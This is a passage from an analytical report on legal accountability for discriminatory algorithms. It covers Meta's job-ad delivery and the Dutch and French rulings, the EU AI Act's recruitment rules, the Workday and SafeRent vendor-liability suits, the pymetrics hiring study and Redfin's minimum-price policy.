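Ekklesia, a British news site, reported that across all six countries men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teachers' jobs. Some results did not fit this pattern. Women made up 45% of the audience for a pilot's job in South Africa and only 39% of the audience for a psychologist's job in India, according to figures carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct. Men far outnumber women among Facebook's users in India, so the figure there does not show that Facebook favoured men.

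Comparing two jobs in the same country answers that objection, because the mix of users affects both audiences equally. But unlike the American audit, these tests did not control for qualifications, so they could not show how far the mechanic ad's audience reflected the shortage of trained women. Under European law, the complainants did not have to show this.

### Indirect discrimination and the burden of proof

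Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are suited to that aim and go no further than necessary.

This rule appears in several directives, which member states must write into national law. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) describes their scopes. One bans racial discrimination in many areas of life. Another covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Two more cover gender, one in employment and one in goods and services. EU law therefore protects a 60-year-old who is not shown a job advertisement because of age, but does not if the advertisement is for a flat. National law may go further, and *Strengthening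 legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU has only partly harmonised this field.

The directives also divide the burden of proof. A claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. This suits a dispute over an algorithm because outsiders can measure who was shown an ad, but only the platform can explain how it chose them.

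### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's European advertising. The Institute upheld the complaint on 18 February 2025. According to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute treated offering job advertisements on Facebook as a service under the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act. Meta therefore had its own duty not to discriminate, whatever the advertisers had done.

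The Institute accepted that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* described the suspected mechanism, in which the algorithm learns from users' clicks and can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to investigate and neutralise such effects, and had not shown that it did so.

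Meta's public defence, given to Global Witness in 2023, was that it did not let employers target job advertisements by gender. This addressed only advertisers' choices, and Global Witness had set no gender target but still got an audience that was 97% women.

The admission about gender might have supported a more serious finding of direct discrimination. EU law defines this to include less favourable treatment because of sex, which an employer or service provider can rarely justify. In *Liapes*, the California court inferred intentional discrimination from the alleged use of age and gender as inputs. The Dutch complaint alleged indirect discrimination, which Meta can try to justify.

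The Institute had already applied equality law to a recommender in 2023. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its own matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. In both cases, the operator remained responsible even though its algorithm had learned from users' choices.

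France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion about Meta on 10 October 2025. It relied on the tests for the childcare and pilot jobs and on wider research into algorithmic discrimination. According to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), both sexes were disadvantaged, because men were less likely to see childcare vacancies and women were less likely to see pilot vacancies. Women could be further disadvantaged if the jobs shown mainly to men paid more. The authority gave Meta three months to take measures to ensure that job advertisements did not discriminate.

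Neither decision binds Meta. Experts cited in Dotto's CNN article, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, said a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the complainants sued. One Dutch lawyer told CNN that the data protection regulator could also fine Meta or order changes to the algorithm. If a company ignores a recommendation from the Défenseur, the Défenseur can issue a formal demand and then publish a report naming the company.

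Meta declined to comment on the Dutch decision. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that the company rejected the French one and said it was considering its options. It is unclear whether Meta has since changed how it delivers job advertisements in Europe. The decisions carry no penalty, so the immediate financial incentive to comply is small. They matter more as groundwork for a lawsuit, particularly because, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) points out, there is little European case law on gender discrimination by algorithms.

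### Could Meta justify the skew?

Meta could argue that showing people vacancies that interest them and finding applicants for employers are legitimate aims. It would then need evidence that its method serves those aims. High click rates alone would be weak evidence, because they do not show who is qualified.

Meta would find it harder to prove necessity. The 2021 audit found smaller gaps when advertisers chose "reach", and Meta already uses VRS for job advertisements in the United States, so less skewed methods exist. Meta could reply that these methods cost employers more for each applicant. But in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer could not justify indirect sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. Cost can still matter alongside other reasons. For example, if a balanced audience produced hardly any applications, Meta could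 argue that the alternative failed to achieve the aim.

### Why no single metric settles it

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women are online, and 900 of the men and 100 of the women are trained mechanics. A garage's advertisement will reach 1,000 people.

| | Delivery A | Delivery B |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women who see it | 800 and 200 | 500 and 500 |
| Impact ratio across the whole audience | 0.25 | 1.00 |
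| Male mechanics reached | 450 of 900 (50%) | 300 of 900 (33%) |
| Female mechanics reached | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Delivery A fails a test of equal exposure but gives qualified men and women the same chance of seeing the ad. Delivery B passes that test but gives qualified men and women different chances. Which delivery is lawful depends on the job's requirements, which neither ratio measures. A is easier to defend if the garage requires a trained mechanic, but if it is offering a traineeship to beginners, existing qualifications cannot explain why men are four times as likely to see the ad under A.

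Another difficulty is that averages can hide skew in individual advertisements. In the French tests, women made up 94% of the audience for the childcare job and 15% of the audience for the pilot's job. If both audiences were the same size, women made up 54.5% of the two combined. A platform that reported only this total would look nearly balanced while showing the childcare job mostly to women and the pilot's job mostly to men.

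European law also has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy. It found that gap too small, on its face, to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. A monitoring system can use a threshold to select advertisements for investigation, but a court would still examine the aim of the practice and the alternatives.

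### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI systems intended for recruitment as high-risk, expressly including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It has no equivalent category for advertising or ranking private homes. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt if they perform only a minor task, but not if they profile individuals, so recommenders that predict each person's behaviour will normally not qualify for the exemption.

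Meta has a separate category for job advertisements, which shows that it expects employers to use its delivery system to find applicants. This weakens any argument Meta might make that it designed the system for all kinds of advertisements, not for recruitment.

Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also assess whether the system complies before launch and monitor its performance afterwards. Unlike New York City's bias audit law, the Act does not prescribe an impact ratio.

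The deployer, usually the employer or recruiter using the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell candidates when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. A job board that builds and operates its own ranking can be both provider and deployer.

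These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so operators have a reason to launch products early and less reason to improve old ones. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue would be nearly $5 billion, compared with the $115,054 it paid in the American housing case. The Act also gives equality bodies access to providers' documentation, which would have helped the Dutch Institute examine an algorithm that outsiders could only test.

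### Measuring bias without holding the data

To monitor a ranking for racial bias, a company must know or estimate people's ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias, but *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exception covers only the data used to develop a system, not the monitoring of its results after launch. The paper found the same gap in the proposal for the 2026 amendments. Explicit consent could allow such monitoring, but applicants who fear rejection may not feel free to refuse an employer.

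The GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data do not excuse Meta's failure to monitor gender, because the GDPR does not class gender or age as sensitive. The restrictions would seriously hinder copying Meta's American method for race, since an estimate of ethnicity based on surname and postcode would probably also count as sensitive data.

He and colleagues propose using multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. After learning the outcome of an application, a candidate may give sensitive information to an independent third party. The third party turns the information into a number, splits it into two random-looking parts, sends one to the recruiter, keeps the other, and deletes the original.

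For example, suppose the code is 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else, and the third party adds a random number to each code before sending it to the recruiter.

| Candidate | Code | Recruiter holds | Third party holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 41 | −40 |
| B | 0 | 17 | −17 |
| C | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Total | 2 | 64 | −62 |

Each side reveals only its total, and the difference, 64 − 62, shows that there are two minority candidates. Neither side can tell from its own column which candidates they are. Calculating selection rates or positions in a ranking takes more steps, but the software works on the split data throughout. Candidates who decline to answer receive a dummy code, so the recruiter cannot see who took part.

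The protection fails if the two sides combine their columns. The published results can also reveal too much about small groups. If a job had only one minority applicant, that group's selection rate would show whether the applicant succeeded.

InfoJobs, a Spanish job board whose staff helped design the system, tried it on 1.78 million applications from about 688,000 candidates. The calculation took 46 minutes, which is fast enough for regular monitoring, and building the system took one data scientist about five months. But InfoJobs used only age and gender, which it already held, and acted as the third party itself. The trial showed that the computation works at scale, but did not test whether candidates would trust an outside organisation with more sensitive data.

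Voluntary answers could also distort the results. If an employer selects 20 of 100 minority applicants, and a quarter of the successful applicants and half of the rejected ones disclose their ethnicity, the measured selection rate is 5 out of 45, or 11%, instead of 20%. Applicants can consent more freely when asked after the decision, but the decision can then influence who answers. Small samples add further uncertainty. With ten minority respondents and a measured selection rate of 30%, the usual margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way.

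## Workday and SafeRent: sellers of scores as defendants

Many applicants for jobs and flats are scored by software that the employer or landlord buys from another company. Two American lawsuits test whether the seller can be liable for discrimination when its customer makes the final choice. The suit against Workday, a personnel software company, began in February 2023 and has not reached trial. The suit against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, ended in a settlement in 2024.

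### What Workday's features do

Someone who clicks on a LinkedIn vacancy often lands on a page that carries the employer's name but runs on Workday. A Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications this way in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

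The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's CV, measures how well they match, and grades the applicant as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch points recruiters to past applicants.

Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or even identify race, age or disability. A skills match could still put older people at a disadvantage. Suppose a posting lists five skills and an applicant has all of them, but her CV describes two in terms that were common twenty years ago. If the software does not recognise those terms, it finds only three skills and gives her a lower grade. No court has found that Workday's software makes this mistake.

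The employer writes the posting, chooses which features to switch on, and decides whom to interview, while Workday supplies the method for grading a CV against the posting. The two sides also disagree about what another tool, Workday Assessment Connector, does. The complaint alleges that it learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday's lawyers replied that it only connects employers to tests sold by other companies.

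### Why a software seller can be an agent

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college, and has worked in technical support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and been turned down for every one. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

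Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on Workday's request to dismiss the suit in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim, so Lin made no finding about how the software works or whether it discriminates.

Workday argued that the employment statutes do not cover a software vendor. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday did so. Fetch may come closer to that description, since it suggests people to recruiters. But the statutes also define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party becomes liable as an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Lin held that rejecting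 applicants and advancing them to interview is such a function, whether a person or a program performs it.

Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It cited a 1993 appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes. Lin answered that the earlier court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, whom employers already control closely, and that Workday did not fit that description. She then asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew about the screening, so on Workday's reading nobody would be liable for it.

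That argument is strongest for intentional discrimination. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does, so an applicant with such a claim could still sue the employer. In practice, though, Mobley would have to sue more than 100 employers separately, and each could say that it had rejected him only once.

Lin also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable as its agent. Under this reasoning, a vendor takes on liability when its software helps make the choice rather than only applying the employer's own criteria.

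She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims for race, age and disability proceed. The EEOC had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

### From one applicant to thousands

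The federal age discrimination statute lets people sue together as a "collective", which each person must choose to join. A judge first decides whether the potential members are similar enough for the court to notify them of the suit. After the two sides exchange evidence, the judge can reconsider whether they are similar enough and break up the group.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Applicants count as not recommended if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application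 automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out which grades count as a recommendation.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that if the group was that large, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against that many people. By November 2026 more than 15,000 had joined, fewer than one in 10,000 of the number Workday had warned about. Requiring people to opt in therefore greatly limits a vendor's exposure, even when the alleged harm is widespread.

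In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims for age, which could have ended the age claim. Workday pointed out that the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta do not allow such claims, and that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants. According to HR Dive, Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the statute protects applicants. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little and guessed that Workday's strategy was to fight everything and delay. But if the case reaches the Ninth Circuit, that court could agree with the courts in Chicago and Atlanta and remove the legal basis for the collective. In July Lin refused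 to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

The same March order dismissed the claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs had not connected them to the state. They amended their complaint to allege that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters. Lin allowed these claims to proceed in June 2026, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for the law firm Duane Morris. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities, so the plaintiffs do not have to show first that a customer is liable. Because the relevant conduct allegedly takes place in California, applicants who live elsewhere may also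 be able to use the state's law.

Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim that the judge had dismissed in March for lack of facts. The new complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can treat employment gaps and medical leave as signs of illness. Workday argued only that the plaintiff had no permission to add this theory, so the order does not settle whether the allegation is convincing.

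### One system or hundreds of configurations?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the suit as a class action as well. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition, whether or not they sign up, so it could be far larger than the collective. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit*, 2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

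Much of the dispute concerns the rule that a disparate impact claimant must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to thousands of local managers, and the Supreme Court held that the women had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. Without something to connect them, the decisions would have needed separate trials.

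Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm supplies what was missing in that case because it applies the same criteria to every applicant. An expert can also rerun it with altered inputs to see what changes, which is impossible with a manager's judgement. They cite Lin's description of Workday's system as a "unified policy" and conclude that claimants are held back more by a lack of data than by gaps in the law.

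Workday disputes that it has one system. It says that two companies built the three features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. The proposed classes would cover thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers over six years. In 2025 Lin answered an early version of this argument by observing that in nearly every large disparate impact case, a policy does more harm in some regions or divisions than in others. She added that Workday could later present evidence that its system does not work in a unified way, which it tries to do in the November filings.

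The strength of the objection depends on what a configuration changes. If employers only write different postings, the same formula grades everyone, much as one written test can be given in many towns. If employers set their own weights, or each gets a separate model, Workday has a much better argument that there are many practices. The claim that two companies built the features is also a serious problem for a class that covers all three, since evidence about one feature would be of little use in assessing another. It would be less of a problem for a class limited to people graded by Candidate Skills Match.

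Kim and Eisler's argument is therefore right about an individual model but may be too optimistic about a product, because a vendor can sell hundreds of models under one name.

### A recommendation or the employer's decision?

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. The plaintiffs point to rejections that came within hours of an application, some in the middle of the night, as signs that nobody read the applications.

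In 2025 Workday went further and said it does not recommend applicants at all. Lin responded by quoting Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and the company's description of the grades. She also held that an applicant need not show that the software rejected anyone automatically. For a court order to stop the practice, it is enough that an applicant had to compete on unequal terms and intends to apply through Workday again. Claims for damages may require more, including evidence that the applicant was qualified.

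A grade can determine the outcome even if a recruiter makes the final decision. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 with the best grades, the other 350 lose their chance without anyone considering them. The software changes nothing if the recruiter reads every CV and ignores the grades.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff could separate these cases. Suppose the software labels applicants who score 60 or more "good" and the rest "fair". Applicants with 59 and 61 have almost identical qualifications, so if employers interview 12% of those with 61 and 5% of those with 59, the label probably accounts for most of the difference. Comparing all "good" applicants with all "fair" ones would not show this, because the "good" group may simply be better qualified.

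### Age data and causation

A string of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination. The 2024 figures amount to about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If someone had that chance each time, independently, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or roughly one in 2,700. That is rare for one person, but among a million people who each sent 100 applications, a perfectly neutral system would still reject about 370 every time. The plaintiffs need to show that the software treats groups differently.

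According to Workday, the plaintiffs have not yet shown this for age. Workday says in its filings that their expert did not analyse age, because the data it handed over does not include applicants' ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The ages are missing partly because of how the service works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in 2025 that Workday stores the applications, but its contracts with customers forbid it to look at applicants' confidential personal data without a court order. Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age.

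That method gets some ages wrong. An analyst who assumes that everyone graduates at 22 would estimate that a 2010 graduate is 38 in 2026, but someone who finished the degree at 30 would be 46. Such errors tend to shrink the measured gap, as do errors in estimating race from a surname and postcode. Applicants who fear age discrimination may also leave out their graduation year.

The plaintiffs' own lawyers may share the blame. In January 2026, two days before the class motion was due, Lin criticised them in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). They had received Workday's customer list in October but had not subpoenaed any employers, and they had left whole volumes of documents unread for months. They said they were still waiting for Workday's bias audits. Lin cancelled the deadline and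 ordered them to explain the delay.

Workday also uses the plaintiffs' declarations against them. The declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason to doubt that the software explains most of those rejections. It does not show that the software has no effect, because most applications fail anywhere. Interview rates would be more informative. Suppose they looked like this:

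| | Under 40, interviewed | 40 and over, interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers with the feature off | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Employers with the feature on | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

The second row shows a gap of four percentage points. The first row suggests that employers create two of those points themselves and the feature adds the other two, so the second row alone would overstate the software's effect. This estimate assumes that the two sets of employers are otherwise alike. Records from the same employer before and after it switched the feature on would give a better estimate.

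The plaintiffs could avoid much of this by comparing the grades themselves across age groups, since their theory is that a poor grade already puts an applicant at a disadvantage. They would still need to know applicants' ages.

### When many employers share one vendor

The best evidence on how a shared vendor affects applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics on about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Pymetrics could not veto or edit the research. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, but the study did not examine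 Workday.

The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted anyone below 0.5 as not recommended. Pymetrics keeps a person's results and reuses them for other applications over the next 330 days.

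Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. The researchers then examined each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as disadvantaging a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, after adjusting for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would otherwise produce. They found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged black applicants and 5.3% disadvantaged Asian applicants. The positions that disadvantaged black applicants received 26% of all applications from black people, nearly 40,000 in total. If the models had recommended black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications would have succeeded.

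Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when added together, as with the French advertisements for childcare workers and pilots. But an employer whose model favours black applicants does not help those another employer rejected.

This finding creates a problem for both sides in the Workday case. The plaintiffs want to treat the software as one policy, but averaging across all employers could hide a real disparity. Workday wants the court to look at each employer and job separately, but Bommasani and colleagues found disparities at that level that pymetrics's earlier analysis of the totals had missed. If Workday's features behaved similarly, some applicants would have strong claims and most would have none. That would support Workday's objection to one large class, but it would also undermine any assurance that its product is fair overall.

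When employers share a vendor, the same people can also be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every model had rejected half its applicants independently of the others, the figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from each position's actual rejection rate. However many applications people made, more of them were rejected for every position they applied to than this baseline predicted.

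They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters working independently would often reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the real applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were deserved.

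The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people, each of whom passed at least 52 of the models. Since people don't apply for every job, the simulation limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried. With that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

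Fewer than half the applicants had stated their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. Games may also work differently from Workday's software, which reads CVs. The study could not establish whether the models predicted good work, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative, so it does not show that any employer broke the law. Even if it did, the law would not help many of the people whom every model rejected. For example, people who play the games slowly for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or disability are not a protected group, however many employers reject them.

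### SafeRent and the tenant score

The Fair Housing Act is not limited to landlords, so a claimant can sue the seller of a tenant score without proving that the seller is the landlord's agent. In 2021 Mary Louis, a black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts. The management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it could not override the screening result.

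With a housing voucher, a public housing authority pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, filed in 2022, the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers. If the rent is $2,000 a month and the authority pays $1,400, the tenant owes only $600. A score that treats her as responsible for the full $2,000 greatly overstates the landlord's risk. The plaintiffs argued that this error mainly hurt black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to hold vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores.

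In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley of the federal court in Massachusetts allowed disparate impact claims against SafeRent under the Fair Housing Act to proceed, although SafeRent argued that landlords decide whom to accept. According to the complaint, SafeRent alone controlled the formula, and landlords relied on a score without seeing how SafeRent had weighed the applicant's record. If that was true, SafeRent had helped make the flat unavailable to the applicant.

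In the same month, a federal judge in Connecticut ruled the other way in a case against the same company, sued under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. A mother wanted her disabled son to move into her flat. The company's software flagged the son to the landlord as having a disqualifying criminal record, which was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. After a trial, the judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not make the company liable, because the landlord chose which kinds of record the software flagged and made the decision itself.

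The facts can explain much of the difference. The Connecticut software applied a landlord's filter, like the spreadsheet in Lin's example, while the Massachusetts software allegedly applied SafeRent's own judgement about who would make a good tenant. The stage of each case also mattered, because Kelley had to assume the allegations were true, whereas the Connecticut judge had heard the evidence.

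SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and Kelley approved the agreement in November 2024. Roughly half of the money was for the renters and the rest for their lawyers. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and cited the time and expense of litigation. For five years it may not show landlords a score, or a recommendation to accept or decline, for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for those applicants. Landlords still receive the background information and have to weigh it themselves.

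This removes a number that landlords treated as final, but nobody yet knows how much it helps. A landlord who sees a poor credit record can still reject the applicant, and may be less consistent than the score was. A score that counted only the tenant's share of the rent might help voucher holders more, and the settlement allows SafeRent to develop one if it passes independent review.

### Contracts, testing and defaults

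When both buyer and seller can be liable, their contract has to settle who pays. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers at Duane Morris advised employers to review the warranties, indemnities and audit rights in their agreements with AI vendors. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the vendor has tested it for disparate impact. An indemnity requires one side to cover the other's losses from a claim. An audit right lets the employer inspect the tool or its results. These terms don't change what either company owes the applicant, who can still sue both.

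Who bears the liability also affects whether anyone fixes the product. Suppose 500 employers use a screening tool and each faces $20,000 a year in expected liability from it, or $10 million in total. Retraining the model would cost $1 million and halve the risk. An employer acting alone would save only $10,000 a year, so it would not pay for the work. A vendor that bears 30% of the liability would save $1.5 million a year, so it has good reason to retrain the model. Employers could also create that incentive by paying a little more for a safer tool, but they would have to know which tool was safer.

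Testing is cheapest for the vendor, which can compare models before launch and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The pymetrics study implies that the vendor should check results for each position as well as overall. Workday's contracts, however, bar it from looking at applicants' personal data, so it cannot measure disparities by age unless its customers let it use that data for testing or run the tests themselves and share the results. Some vendors may prefer not to know about disparities, since the plaintiffs in the Workday case are seeking the company's bias audits. Bussing acknowledges this risk but advises employers to monitor their outcomes, with a lawyer's help to protect the findings, because she expects problems found early to cost less than a lawsuit.

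Defaults matter because many customers never change them. A cautious vendor could turn automatic rejection off by default and send applications the software cannot score to a person instead of placing them at the bottom of the list. It could also hide the grade until the recruiter has read the CV. Each of these changes takes up time that the employer bought the software to save. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,400 applications, and reading every CV for two minutes would take 80 hours.

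Lin's distinction also gives vendors a reason to change their products. If a vendor is liable for its own recommendations but not for applying a customer's criteria, it can replace its grade with settings that let the employer choose the weights. The employer would then be responsible for a ranking it had designed without the vendor's data or expertise. An applicant who suspected discrimination would have to challenge each employer's settings separately, and would face the same difficulty that the women who sued Wal-Mart could not overcome.

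## Home search and steering, from Redfin to chatbots

SafeRent's score affected people who had already applied for a flat. Brokers and property sites have an effect earlier, when people are deciding which homes to consider. Steering home seekers by race or another protected characteristic used to require an agent who could see who the client was. Software can now produce a similar result through a rule about prices, a ranking learned from clicks, or a chatbot's neighbourhood recommendations.

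### Redfin's minimum price

Redfin is a Seattle brokerage that does most of its business online. It employs its own agents, charges lower commissions than traditional brokers, and gives buyers a partial refund where state law allows. It also used to set a minimum home price in each area. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Redfin Investigation*, Redfin would not list homes priced below the minimum, show them to buyers, or handle the offers and closings. The Alliance, a federation of civil rights groups, investigated the policy for two years with nine of its members.

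The groups compared zip codes where at least 70% of residents were white with those where at least 70% were minorities, the Daily Herald reported. They found that Redfin refused service more often in the non-white zip codes and offered its best service more often in the white ones. In October 2020 they sued under the Fair Housing Act, alleging a disparate impact by race and national origin in ten metropolitan areas. They said that in one month Redfin's minimum home price for service was $700,000 in Detroit and $250,000 in the mostly white areas around the city.

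Redfin replied that it did not consider race. A spokesperson quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Redfin settles in digital redlining case* called price "the only fair and objective way" to decide, because price determines Redfin's fees.

An example shows why that reply was not enough. Suppose a broker spends $4,500 of agents' time on each sale and earns 1.5% of the price. It breaks even at $300,000 and refuses to handle cheaper homes. If 80% of the homes for sale in a mostly white district cost more than that, but only 30% in a mostly black district do, the impact ratio is 0.38 (30% divided by 80%). A single citywide minimum can therefore create a large disparity, and Redfin's minimums varied from place to place.

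The broker in the example has a genuine reason for its rule, so the dispute would move to the second and third steps of a disparate impact claim. The complaint in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. Redfin Corp* (2020) challenged Redfin's justification by alleging that Redfin guaranteed itself a minimum commission on every sale, whatever the price. If that minimum covered the cost of a sale, Redfin did not lose money on cheap homes. The Detroit figures were also hard to explain by cost. At the same percentage commission, a $700,000 home earns Redfin 2.8 times as much as a $250,000 home, so Redfin would have needed to show that a sale in the city cost it far more than one outside.

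Redfin might have been able to show some of this. It told HousingWire that it loses money on low-priced homes every year "by design" (*Redfin settles Fair Housing Act lawsuit*). No court examined its accounts, because the parties settled in April 2022.

### What the settlement changed

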